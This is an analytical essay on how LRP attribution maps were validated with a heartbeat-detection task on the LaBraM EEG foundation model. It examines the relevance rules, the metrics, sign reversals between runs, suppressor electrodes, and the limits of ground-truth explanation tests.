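Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used the modified-gradient version of LXT, the software library that accompanies AttnLRP, for the Transformer part of LaBraM. Its rules are equivalent to the epsilon rule with *ε* = 0. For LaBraM's convolutional layers, which process each one-second piece before the attention layers, they used the gamma rule with *γ* = 0.25, except at the input, where they used the w-squared rule. Both rules had a stabilising term of 10⁻⁶.

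These choices resemble a preset in Zennit, a second library the study used. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the preset combines *γ* = 0.25 for convolutions with the epsilon rule for fully connected layers. The preset's input rule is for values with known limits, such as pixels. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues say they used the w-squared rule instead because voltages have no such limits.

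The value of 0.25 therefore looks like a convention carried over from image models. Achtibat and colleagues found that the best *γ* depends on the model and the data, and that the epsilon rule gave clean maps for language models but noisy ones for image Transformers. For images, they applied the gamma rule to the Transformer's linear layers as well as to the convolutions.

Achtibat and colleagues scored relevance maps for one image model by removing parts of the image in order of relevance and measuring how the output changed. A random map scores about zero on this test. Changing from the epsilon to the gamma rule raised the score of the older method, which treats attention weights as constants, from 2.5 to 6.1. EEG is a continuous signal, more like an image than a text, so the epsilon rule in LaBraM's Transformer part may have left noise that the gamma rule would have reduced.

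The convolutions have little effect on the map of electrodes because they process each electrode's signal separately. The gamma and w-squared rules can therefore move relevance between time points but not between electrodes. An electrode's total relevance depends on the Transformer part, apart from what the biases in the convolutions absorb. The w-squared rule mainly affects the timing. Because it doesn't depend on the voltages, it spreads relevance over the length of a filter even if only one sample in that stretch stood out.

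### From scores to maps

Each logit has 51,200 scores, one per voltage, so explaining all 800 logits would produce about 41 million scores for four seconds of EEG. To save storage, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues explained two positive and two negative logits per window, then combined the results over all windows.

Let *R*(*n*, *k*, *c*, *t*) be the score of electrode *c* at time *t* when LRP explains logit *k* of window *n*. Adding over windows and logits gives a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each time point:

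*A*(*c*, *t*) = Σₙ Σₖ *R*(*n*, *k*, *c*, *t*)

The sum of a row is the electrode's score on the spatial map, and the sum of a column is one point on the time course:

*S*(*c*) = Σₜ *A*(*c*, *t*)

*T*(*t*) = Σ_c *A*(*c*, *t*)

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues give each electrode on the spatial map a cell of uniform colour, which helps prevent confusion with the smoothly shaded maps that show brain activity.

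Positive and negative scores can cancel in these sums. If one electrode has a score of 5 at the R-peak and −5 during the T wave, while another has scores of 1 and 0, the spatial map shows 0 for the first and 1 for the second, even though the first had much larger scores.

An electrode's scores can also cancel when they are added across decisions. Ignoring biases, the scores for a "no beat" logit add up to a negative number, so an electrode that always supports the right answer tends to have positive scores for beats and negative scores for the gaps between them. With equal numbers of both, its total could be close to zero, and the sign would depend on which kind of logit was larger in magnitude. This might be one reason the heartbeat maps from different training runs were identical except that their signs were reversed.

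One remedy is to multiply each score by the sign of its logit before adding, so that a positive score always means support for the decision. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues do this when they rank electrodes for single decisions in a separate test on the movement task, but they don't mention this step when they describe the summed maps.

Another remedy is to ignore the signs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, averages the absolute values of the scores. This keeps real effects from cancelling, but it does the same for random ones, so an electrode with noisy scores may look important. The result also depends on when one drops the signs. The electrode that scored 5 and −5 totals 10 if one drops them before adding and 0 if one drops them afterwards. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues drop them afterwards when they compare runs, which handles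 the reversals between runs but can't restore anything that cancelled within a run.

A large total at Iz means that Iz received large scores, or at least many small ones of the same sign. A total near zero at another electrode is weaker evidence that its scores were small, because large positive and negative scores may have cancelled out.

Summing relevance across people can also make the model's behaviour look more uniform than it is. In Hakomäki's small sample, the artefact was stronger on the left in some people and on the right in others. If the model relied on the stronger side in each person, the electrodes on either side would receive relevance from only some people, while Iz, on the midline, could receive it from everyone.

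The average reference also affects the map, because LRP stops at the voltages the network receives, which already have the mean subtracted. In the invented example of four electrodes, raw voltages of 8, 4, 2 and 2 microvolts became 4, 0, −2 and −2. If a model's output were just the first referenced voltage, all of its relevance, 4, would fall on the first electrode. But the subtraction is itself a weighted sum, and applying the epsilon rule to it gives the raw voltages relevances of 6, −1, −0.5 and −0.5. With 64 electrodes, the shares of the other electrodes are usually much smaller, but relevance at Iz still belongs to a trace to which every electrode in the average has contributed.

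The time course has a more serious problem. It lines up the scores by their position in the four-second window, but heartbeats can fall anywhere within it. Over many windows, the time course would therefore be roughly flat even if all the relevance lay within 50 milliseconds of the R-peaks. Testing the prediction about timing would require shifting each set of scores before adding them, so that the moment the logit refers to is always at time zero.

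## What did the heartbeat test on an EEG foundation model do and find?

In all five training runs of the heartbeat detector, relevance was concentrated at Iz, where Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues had expected it. The detector was only moderately good. It separated time points with a heartbeat from those without one well above chance, but probably only about one in ten of the time points it flagged carried a heartbeat label. That low figure comes partly from the model and partly from how the task defines a heartbeat.

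### Recordings and labels

The recordings come from AffectiveVR, a dataset that is not yet public. Its 47 participants, with a mean age of 27, watched virtual-reality scenes and reported their feelings on a touchpad while wearing a 64-electrode EEG cap and three ECG electrodes. The dataset's providers excluded four people for poor data quality. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues excluded two more who had reported the same feeling almost throughout, which is a problem for the emotion tasks but not for the heartbeat test. They used data from 29 of the remaining 41 people for training, 4 for validation and 8 for the final test. Nobody was in more than one group, so the test scores measure performance on new people.

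The model received only the EEG, while the labels came from the ECG. Software located the R-peaks in the ECG, and the data's curators corrected them by hand. Time points in the 20-millisecond window around each R-peak got the label 1, and all others got 0.

Thorough cleaning of the EEG would have ruined this task by removing the heartbeat artefact. In *Linking brain–heart interactions to emotional arousal in immersive virtual reality*, Fourcade, Klotzsche and colleagues (2024) removed the heart's electric field from similar recordings with independent component analysis. This method splits a recording into statistically independent sources, and they discarded an average of about one heart component per person. For AffectiveVR, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues list only filtering, average referencing and resampling, so the artefact should remain.

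The heartbeat artefact may not have been equally strong in everyone. *Concealed, Unobtrusive Ear-Centered EEG Acquisition* reports that the heart's signal can be recovered from only some recordings, both with ordinary caps and with electrodes around the ear. If two or three of the eight test people had hardly any artefact, an average score would combine good detection in some people with near-chance detection in others. The heartbeat study gives no scores for individual people.

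The number of electrodes is also uncertain. The study's statistics on its arousal maps, which come from the same recordings, compare each electrode with 885 scores from all the others in 15 runs. That is 59 other electrodes per run, so those maps had 60 electrodes, not 64. If the heartbeat model also received 60 but the average reference covered all 64, the other 59 traces would no longer add up to the exact negative of the trace at Iz.

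### LaBraM

*Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data* (Jiang, Zhao and Lu, 2024) introduces LaBraM (Large Brain Model), which is designed to handle recordings with different lengths and sets of electrodes. Its twelve attention layers take at most 256 one-second pieces of signal, called patches, at once, enough for four seconds of EEG from 64 electrodes.

The 2,500 hours of EEG for pretraining came from around 20 datasets. Jiang and colleagues first tried to train a network to reconstruct the raw signal, but the training did not converge, which they blamed on the noise in EEG. So they trained a separate network, the tokenizer, to assign each patch a code from a fixed list. The code had to preserve enough information for a decoder to predict the patch's frequency spectrum (the strength and phase of each frequency). They then hid some of the patches and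 trained LaBraM to predict their codes from the visible patches. None of this used heartbeat labels, though the recordings presumably contained heartbeat artefacts.

LaBraM comes in three sizes, with 5.8, 46 and 369 million parameters. The heartbeat test used the smallest, which is the only one available pretrained, according to *MAGE* (2026), a paper on another EEG model. The larger versions might not have done much better. When Jiang and colleagues tested LaBraM on telling normal from abnormal clinical recordings, the smallest version reached a balanced accuracy of 81.4 per cent and the largest 82.6.

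For a new task, Jiang and colleagues average the final vectors of all the patches and pass the result to a new output layer. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues describe their output layer as linear but do not say whether they kept the averaging. If they did, all 800 outputs for a window came from a single average of some 250 patch vectors. Averaging could have lost information about exactly when each beat occurred, making the detector's timing less precise.

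### Training

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights. They did this five times, and the runs differed randomly in the output layer's starting values, the order of the data and which units dropout switched off during training.

Few time points belong to a heartbeat, so a model could keep its training error low by rarely reporting one. Errors on beats therefore counted 6.33 times as much as errors elsewhere. An automated search picked this weight from a range of 5 to 8, using balanced accuracy on data from the four people used for validation.

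The weight has a side effect. Suppose the EEG around some time point implies a probability *p* that it belongs to a beat. Leaving aside the study's other training adjustments, the weighted error is smallest if the model answers "beat" whenever

6.33*p* > 1 − *p*

which means whenever *p* is above about 14 per cent. A model that follows this rule will answer "beat" in many cases where "no beat" is much more likely. Some of the false alarms are therefore what the training asked for.

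### How well the model detected heartbeats

Across the five runs, the mean balanced accuracy was 75.0 per cent (standard deviation 0.3 percentage points), the mean AUROC was 0.830 (SD 0.003) and the mean F1 score was 0.171 (SD 0.004). The random differences in training therefore had little effect on the scores. All the runs used the same eight test people, so the standard deviations do not show how the scores would vary with other people.

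Balanced accuracy is the mean of two rates. Sensitivity is the share of beat time points that the model flags as beats, and specificity is the share of the remaining time points that it leaves unflagged:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

A detector that ignores the EEG gets a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. If it always answers "beat", for example, its sensitivity is 100 per cent and its specificity is zero. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure when one class is rare. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the example of a test in which 1 per cent of cases are positive. A rule that never predicts a positive is right 99 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

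An AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.830 means that a randomly chosen beat time point has a higher output than a randomly chosen non-beat time point 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

F1 looks much worse. Its formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of beat time points that the model flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other time points that it flags by mistake. Correct "no beat" answers, which make up most of the test, do not enter the formula at all.

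The three counts are not in the study, but one can estimate them from the scores if one assumes a heart rate. At 70 beats a minute, the labels cover 70 × 0.02 = 1.4 seconds of each minute, or about 2.3 per cent of the time points. Call the sensitivity *s*. A balanced accuracy of 75 per cent makes the specificity 1.5 − *s*, so the model wrongly flags a share *s* − 0.5 of the other time points. Putting these into the formula for F1 and simplifying gives

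F1 ≈ 0.0467*s* / (*s* − 0.465)

For this to equal 0.171, *s* must be about 0.64, which gives a specificity of about 0.86. The estimated counts for an average four-second window are as follows.

| | Flagged as beat | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as beat | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Not labelled as beat | 109 | 672 | 781 |
| Total | 121 | 679 | 800 |

The model found roughly 64 per cent of the heartbeat time points, and about one in ten of its flags was correct. The share of heartbeat time points it found rises with the assumed heart rate, from about 61 per cent at 60 beats a minute to 70 per cent at 90, but the share of correct flags hardly changes.

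F1 is low mainly because beats are rare. The model wrongly flags only 14 per cent of the time points without a beat, but there are about 42 of those for every time point with one. With the same sensitivity and specificity and equal numbers in the two classes, F1 would be about 0.72. The model's F1 of 0.171 is still well above what guessing can achieve. At 70 beats a minute, a detector that ignores the EEG can reach an F1 of at most about 0.046, by always answering "beat".

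The narrow label also lowers the score. A QRS complex lasts about 100 milliseconds, or 20 samples, and only 4 of these carry the label. A detector that flagged all of every QRS complex and nothing else would have a balanced accuracy of about 95 per cent but an F1 of only 0.33. The narrow label can't explain all of LaBraM's false alarms, however. The unlabelled parts of the QRS complexes add up to about 75 samples per window, and the model wrongly flagged about 109, so at least three in ten of the false alarms must lie outside the QRS complex.

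Engineers usually score heartbeat detectors more leniently. *QRS Detector Performance Evaluation Aware of Temporal Accuracy and Presence of Noise* gives the usual tolerance as 60 to 160 milliseconds from the true peak. In *Robust detection of heartbeats using association models*, Jeon, Yu and colleagues (2016) allowed 150 milliseconds when testing a heart monitor that uses EEG when the ECG and blood pressure signals are too noisy. Others first merge neighbouring flags into one detection per beat. In *Toward robust AI-based ECG R-peak detection for real-time physiological monitoring*, Boström, Jonsäll and colleagues (2026) did this and reached an F1 of 0.96 on people riding a virtual roller coaster, but their model had the ECG itself as input.

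LaBraM's 0.171 is not comparable with such figures, because it is calculated over time points rather than beats. The published scores also don't show how many beats the model found. It flagged 64 per cent of the labelled time points, which could mean all four samples in 64 per cent of the beats and none in the rest, or two or three samples in every beat.

### The map

The study shows one heartbeat map, and according to its caption, all relevance is concentrated at Iz. It omits the maps from the other runs because they were "truly identical across all runs apart from sign flips". All five models started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on data from the same people, so some agreement between them was expected.

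"All relevance" is a judgement made by eye from colours, which can mislead when one electrode dominates. If each of the other 60 or so electrodes had 5 per cent of the score at Iz, they would look almost blank on an ordinary colour scale, but together they would have about three times as much relevance as Iz. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues calculated each electrode's share of the total, ignoring signs, for the arousal and movement maps, but they give no such figure for Iz in the heartbeat map.

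It is also unclear which decisions the map summarises. The study applied LRP to two positive and two negative outputs per window, but doesn't specify whether "positive" refers to the label or to the model's answer. If it refers to the label, by the estimate above the model missed about a third of the beats used for the map. If it refers to the model's answer, about nine in ten of the positive decisions used for the map are false alarms, though many of these may be close to a real beat.

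Either way, the map combines right and wrong decisions. This doesn't make the map unfaithful, since a model that relies on Iz may also do so when it is wrong, for instance when a neck muscle near Iz produces a spike that resembles a heartbeat. But the prediction is about how a detector succeeds, so a separate map of the correctly detected beats would test it better.

### Reversed signs

In some runs the colours of the map were reversed, so Iz had positive relevance in one run and negative relevance in another. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) states the usual reading for images, that positive relevance is evidence for a class and negative relevance is evidence against it. Taken literally, this would mean that the signal at Iz counted as evidence for a heartbeat in some models and against one in others.

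The reversals are puzzling because the labels fix the sign of the output. They define "beat" as positive in every run, and all five models learned to give higher outputs at beats. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues report the reversals but do not explain them.

One possible cause is that scores at beats and between beats partly cancel when summed. Suppose Iz receives 90 per cent of the relevance in every decision, and biases contribute nothing. In one run, the outputs are 1.2 at beats and −1.0 between them. Two of each add up to 0.4, and Iz gets 0.36. In another run, the outputs are 1.0 and −1.2, and Iz gets −0.36. The two maps have opposite signs even though Iz supported the right answer every time. But a small change can flip the sign like this only if the sum is close to zero, which would be quite a coincidence for models whose scores were so similar.

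Biases offer an explanation that needs no such coincidence. As the worked example of conservation showed, they absorb part of the relevance, and that part never reaches the map. Imagine two models that both give 1 at a beat and −1 between beats:

| | Bias | Input at a beat | Input between beats | Sum of inputs on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

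The two models give identical outputs, but their maps have opposite signs because they divide a constant differently between the bias and the input. Nobody has shown that this happened in LaBraM, but it would be easy to investigate by mapping the beats and the gaps separately, or by subtracting the gap map from the beat map. In the invented example, the difference is 2 for both models, because the input contributes 2 more at a beat than between beats.

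A third possibility is that the runs really did learn to use Iz in different ways. The published maps cannot rule this out.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues handle the sign reversals by using only the magnitude of the relevance. They argue that the magnitudes are stable from run to run, which suggests that the spatial structure of the decision process is also stable. This is reasonable if the aim is to find where the model gets its information, but it makes the test easier to pass, because a map that treats Iz as evidence against every heartbeat would pass just like one that treats it as evidence in favour.

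The reversed sign also rules out some stricter ways of scoring the map. Arras and colleagues tested attribution methods on sentences in which the form of a verb depends on its subject, and one of their measures was the share of positive relevance that fell on the subject. The equivalent for heartbeats would be the share of positive relevance at Iz when the model correctly detects a beat. But with the sign reversed, a map with all its relevance at Iz would have no positive relevance there.

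Using only magnitudes also discards whether two electrodes have the same or opposite signs, which reversing the whole map would preserve. At the R-peak, the artefact usually has opposite polarity at the back of the head and the forehead. Relative signs would help show whether a model uses both as evidence for a beat or uses the forehead to correct the signal from the back.

### Checks that the study did not report for heartbeats

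The clearest omission is a time course of relevance, since timing is the most certain part of the prediction. Without one, the relevance at Iz might fall during the QRS complex, the T wave, or moments unrelated to the heartbeat.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues did carry out several other checks, but on the emotion and movement tasks.

| Check | Heartbeats | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each electrode's share of relevance, with a statistical test | No | Arousal, movement |
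| Comparison with another attribution method | No | Movement, one model |
| Masking electrodes in order of relevance | No | Movement, one model |
| Results for a model trained from random weights | No | Arousal, valence, movement |
| Map of a model with no training at all | No | No |

The study's appendix lists training settings for a heartbeat model that starts from random weights, with beats weighted slightly higher, at 6.47. The results cover only the fine-tuned model, and the main text says the experiment was restricted to it. A map from the randomly initialized model would have shown whether the concentration at Iz depends on pretraining.

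### Why Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues considered the result sufficient

They call a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent sufficient for checking an attribution method because it is well above the 50 per cent of a model that cannot tell the classes apart. A mediocre detector can be enough for this purpose, but it must have learned something about heartbeats, or there would be no strategy for the map to show. The model's AUROC of 0.830 on people whose data it had not seen clearly shows that it had learned something about them.

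They support the map with one observation, that the relevance was at Iz, the electrode nearest the heart. They conclude that the map fully agrees with the expected strategy, call the validation unambiguous and say that it lends confidence to their use of LRP on the other tasks. One electrode is weak support for this, because a detector could also do well with other electrodes. The scores show that the model picked up a signal related to the heartbeat, but the only evidence in the experiment for which electrode it used is the map itself.

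The limitations that Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues state mostly concern the study as a whole. EEG foundation models do not yet perform consistently better on the emotion and movement tasks, which limits what anyone can learn by explaining them. They chose LRP based on their own validation experiments and earlier comparisons with non-Transformer EEG models, and they recommend comparing more attribution methods on foundation models. They also warn that EEG maps are hard to interpret and that inspecting them by eye, as they did, is open to subjective bias. The bias warning applies especially to the heartbeat map, because they report no other assessment of it.

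## Is the model's own strategy known, or only the signal in the data?

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues describe heartbeat detection both as a task with "a known expected decision strategy" and as one with "known ground truth". The first description is accurate, but the ground truth is known only for the data. The ECG gives the time of every beat, and physiologists know roughly where on the scalp the heart's field is strong. Nobody knew beforehand what LaBraM would do with that field. Domeniconi and colleagues call ground truth on real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason.

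### A joint test of model and method

A relevance map is the product of a model and an attribution method, so whether it agrees with the expected strategy depends on both.

| | The method is faithful | The method is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on Iz** | Pass. The map is right about the model. | Usually a fail, and the method is at fault. A pass if the method's errors happen to favour Iz. |
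| **The model relies on other electrodes** | Fail, although the map is right about the model. | Usually a fail. A pass if the method's errors happen to favour Iz, and then the map is wrong about the model. |

A pass can occur in three of the four cells, and so can a fail. How strongly a pass supports the method's faithfulness depends on the probability *m* that the model relies on Iz and the probability *q* that an unfaithful method highlights Iz, regardless of what the model relies on. A faithful method passes with probability *m* and an unfaithful one with probability *q*, so a pass is *m*/*q* times as likely with a faithful method as with an unfaithful one.

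If *m* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.05, for example, the ratio is 16, which is strong evidence for the method. If *q* is 0.5, the ratio is only 1.6. The experimenter doesn't need to be certain of the model's strategy, as long as *m* is well above *q*. A failed test is harder to interpret, because when *m* is 0.8, even a perfectly faithful method would fail one time in five.

The choice of model can completely change the result of evaluating an explanation method. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) took a network that recognises diseases in chest X-rays and trained one version further to place its attribution maps inside the regions that radiologists had outlined, and another to place them outside. For one condition, a widening of the central part of the chest, both versions had an AUROC of 0.87. With the same attribution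 method, however, the highest point of the map fell inside the outline in 93 per cent of images for the first version and in none for the second.

Because this training acted directly on the maps, it may have changed the maps more than it changed what the network relied on. The experiment shows that the score depends on both the network and the explanation method, but not which of the two was responsible. In a wider comparison of four methods, LRP maps were the hardest to steer this way.

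Networks with ordinary training can differ just as much. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) used networks that take graphs (sets of nodes joined by connections) as input. In one task, each graph had either a "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a ring of five nodes attached to it, and the network had to tell which. Three types of network made no errors.

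The task's designers intended the house to be the correct explanation. But a house has one more connection than a five-node ring, so the average number of connections per node also separates the two classes perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues scored one attribution method's maps against both possible explanations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance.

| Expected explanation | Network type GIN | Network type GESN |
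|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Nodes with many connections | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If we judged the method only by the house, it would seem to work on one network and do rather badly on the other. It probably worked on both, and the networks had learned different rules. Fontanesi and colleagues inferred those rules partly from the maps, which is somewhat circular, but the second rule certainly exists and works.

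### An electrode that helps without recording the heartbeat

A detector can also depend on an electrode that doesn't pick up the heartbeat at all. Suppose electrode 1 records the heartbeat *h* plus some noise *n*, and electrode 2 records only the noise:

*x*₁ = *h* + *n*

*x*₂ = *n*

The best linear detector subtracts electrode 2 from electrode 1, which leaves exactly *h*. Electrode 2 is a suppressor, an input that carries no information about the target but helps the model by cancelling noise in another input.

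With a heartbeat of 3 and noise of 2, the inputs are 5 and 2 and the output is 3. Under the epsilon rule (with *ε* = 0), the relevances are 5 and −2. An expert who knows where the heart's signal is would expect relevance at electrode 1 only. A map that showed only electrode 1 would match that expectation but misdescribe the model, because without subtracting electrode 2 the output would be 5 instead of 3.

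The relevance of the suppressor changes from beat to beat with the noise.

| Heartbeat | Noise | Inputs | Output | Relevance of electrode 1 | Relevance of electrode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 and 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 and −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the electrode without a heartbeat has twice the relevance of the electrode with one. But the totals over the three beats are 9 and 0, because the suppressor's scores cancel. The same happens over many beats if the noise is positive as often as negative. With 100 beats and a noise standard deviation of 2, the totals would be about 300 and 0, each give or take 20. Summing the absolute scores would instead give about 310 and 160, which would reveal the suppressor.

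Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues made the heartbeat map by adding up signed scores over all windows. After this summing, a detector that relied on Iz alone would produce a map with all its relevance at Iz, and a detector that subtracted a noise electrode from Iz at every beat would produce roughly the same map.

Real electrodes share only part of their noise. If electrode 2 also had noise of its own, with the same standard deviation of 2, the best detector would subtract only half of *x*₂. This would still reduce the noise in the output from 2 to about 1.4. Most electrodes pick up some of the heart's field, so a perfect suppressor for Iz is unlikely. But other electrodes low on the head probably pick up much of the same neck-muscle noise as Iz, so a good detector might well subtract a fraction of their signals.

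### Weights and activation patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a general problem of interpreting linear models. A forward model describes how a signal inside the body produces the recordings, and therefore at which electrodes it appears. A backward model, or decoder, estimates the signal from the recordings. Its weights depend on the noise as well as the signal, so an electrode that records only noise may have a large weight, and an electrode that records the signal may have a weight of zero.

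One can convert a decoder's weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the decoded signal appears at each electrode. For a decoder with a single output *ŝ*, the value at electrode *i* is

*a*ᵢ = cov(*x*ᵢ, *ŝ*) / var(*ŝ*)

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the electrode's voltage rises and falls with the output. In the example, the output is *h* and electrode 1 records *h* plus unrelated noise, so their covariance equals the variance of *h* and electrode 1 has a pattern value of 1. Electrode 2 is unrelated to *h* and has a pattern value of 0. A third electrode that recorded a noisier copy of electrode 1 would also have a pattern value of 1, but its best weight would be 0 because it adds no new information.

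| | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 (noise only) | Electrode 3 (noisier copy of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the decoder | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Knowledge of the heart's field lets an experimenter predict the activation pattern, meaning where the heartbeat signal appears in the EEG. The heartbeat test compares this prediction with an attribution method's description of the decoder. The two need not agree, even if the method describes the decoder faithfully.

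Whether a researcher should use a decoder's weights or the patterns computed from them depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a brain function originates. Decoder weights are a poor guide to that. Neuroscientists still convert weights to patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study based on magnetic recordings, does so because raw weights are often large at places that only help to cancel correlated noise. It then uses only the size of the pattern values, since their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how to label the classes.

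Wilming and colleagues (2023) extended the problem from weights to attribution methods in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They derived formulas for the scores that popular methods give in a classification problem with two inputs, one of them a suppressor. When the inputs were correlated, several methods gave the suppressor some importance. The suppressor's weight could be more than twice that of the informative input. This would happen in the electrode example if the noise were three times as strong at electrode 1 as at electrode 2, because the detector would then have to subtract 3*x*₂. The methods that gave the suppressor zero importance all explicitly used the correlations in the training data.

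*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the question to non-linear image tasks, in which the model has to recognise small shapes made of four squares. It treats giving importance to a pure suppressor as undesirable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this a formal requirement, the statistical association property, which says that a method should give importance only to inputs that are statistically related to the target. The practical argument is that changing a suppressor has no effect on the target, so its importance would mislead someone who reads it as a hint about what to change in the world. A method that highlights suppressors also doesn't help much in finding confounders, which, unlike suppressors, are statistically related to the target.

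The −2 at electrode 2 is an error by this standard but correct by the standard of faithfulness, because the detector subtracts that electrode's signal. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use faithfulness as the standard in their 2026 framework, even for models that rely on undesirable correlations.

The right standard depends on the use. Exposing a model that relies on eye movements requires a faithful map. But even a perfectly faithful map can include electrodes that are unrelated to the mental state, so faithfulness alone is not enough for forming a hypothesis about the brain, which requires electrodes that are related to that state.

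### Other ways to detect a heartbeat

Besides the R-peak at Iz, a detector could use the T wave, the pulse artefact, the reversed signal towards the forehead or the rhythm of neighbouring beats.

| Strategy | Where and when relevance would fall | Would a map summed over time reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| R-peak at Iz | Iz, at the beat | Yes |
| T wave | Largely the same electrodes, about 300 ms later | Hardly |
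| Pulse artefact | Electrodes near arteries, about 200 ms later | Only if those electrodes are away from Iz |
| Reversed signal at distant electrodes | Forehead, at the beat | Yes, unless the scores cancel |
| Rhythm of neighbouring beats | Same electrodes as for the R-peak, about one interval earlier and later | No |

If LRP is faithful, the published map is evidence against the model relying on signals from the forehead or from arteries elsewhere on the head. The map can't show whether the model uses the R-peak, the T wave or the rhythm.

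A model could use the rhythm of the heartbeat to report a beat correctly even if that beat's own artefact had disappeared in the noise. If successive intervals between beats typically differ by 40 milliseconds, which is plausible for a person at rest, a model that has located the beats before and after a missing one can place it at the midpoint with a typical error of 20 milliseconds. The chance that the midpoint falls inside the 20-millisecond labelled window is then about 38 per cent, well above the 14 per cent threshold at which the weighted training favours the answer "beat".

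The difference does not matter to someone who only wants to know which electrode the model relied on, because the T wave and the neighbouring beats also reach the model through the heart's electric field. But passing the test then supports LRP only as a way of locating electrodes.

The average reference creates a more awkward alternative, because the other electrodes together can contain the complete trace of Iz. In the invented example with referenced voltages of 4, 0, −2 and −2, one detector might output the first voltage, and another might add up the other three and reverse the sign. Both give the same output for every possible recording, but their relevance maps are entirely different:

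- First detector: 4, 0, 0, 0
- Second detector: 0, 0, 2, 2

Both maps are faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that if two features track the label identically, models built on them make identical predictions, so comparing predictions cannot distinguish the models. Testing LaBraM on a thousand more people would therefore not show which kind of detector it was.

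The training method gives some reason to expect the first kind of detector. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues penalised large weights during training. With 64 electrodes, the first detector needs a single weight of 1, while the second needs 63 weights of −1, whose squares add up to 63. In a linear model, the penalty would favour a solution close to the first. LaBraM is far from linear, so this is only weak evidence.

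### Does a simple task narrow the gap?

The best-known statement of the objection is *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), by Faber and colleagues, which concerns explanations of graph networks. If a network doesn't use the pattern that the designers planted, it is a mistake to compare its explanation with that pattern, because a correct explanation may score poorly. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a network may not use the planted pattern because the data contain several patterns that are each sufficient, or because the network is a weak predictor that uses an entirely different rationale.

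Both partial and redundant cues occur in published tests. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined a benchmark in which a house was again the official explanation, and found that the square or the triangle alone predicted the label nearly as well for several types of node. In *AttributionLab* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained an image network on a task in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge, so a perfect score does not guarantee that a network uses every cue the designer intended.

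Researchers usually address this question by making the task so simple that one cue dominates. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated pictures of three to ten solid objects on a plain grey surface, each with a question. For almost 40,000 of the questions, only one object was relevant to the answer. The background was the same in every picture, so it contained no information. The objects often stood close together or overlapped, which made it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

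Arras, Osman and Samek also required only that most of the map's relevance fall on the target object, not that it cover the whole object, because a network might recognise a cube from one corner. This answers part of the objection about partial cues. It does not rule out a sufficient cue outside the target, which the plain background is meant to exclude.

The heartbeat task is even better protected against one kind of shortcut, in which a model relies on where the data came from. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* discusses networks that seemed to detect a respiratory infection in chest X-rays but relied on differences between the sources of the positive and negative images. In the heartbeat task, the label changes several times within each four-second window, so the person, the equipment and the recording session can't predict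 it. LaBraM clearly beat chance on new people, so it must have used something synchronized with the heartbeat.

The reply is much weaker for the electrode. In the pictures, only the target object is informative, whereas the heart's field reaches most of the scalp. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal chose simulated EEG partly because it is very hard to ensure that a model trained on real EEG learns from only one feature.

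LaBraM's moderate score alone also doesn't show that the model needed Iz, because other strategies could reach the same score. If the noise is bell-shaped, a single signal about 1.35 times as large as the standard deviation of its noise would give both the balanced accuracy of 75 per cent and the AUROC of 0.83. If Iz had such a signal, four other electrodes, each with half that ratio and with unrelated noise, would together do just as well, because the ratio grows with the square root of their number (0.675 × √4 = 1.35). Neighbouring electrodes share noise, so it might take more than four, but the cap has about 60 others.

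The agreement between the five runs is slightly informative, even though they shared pretrained weights. The fine-tuned movement models also shared a starting point, yet their maps fell into two distinct groups, so starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee similar maps. Training on heartbeats apparently leads to one solution more reliably, but the agreement can't show that this solution relies on Iz.

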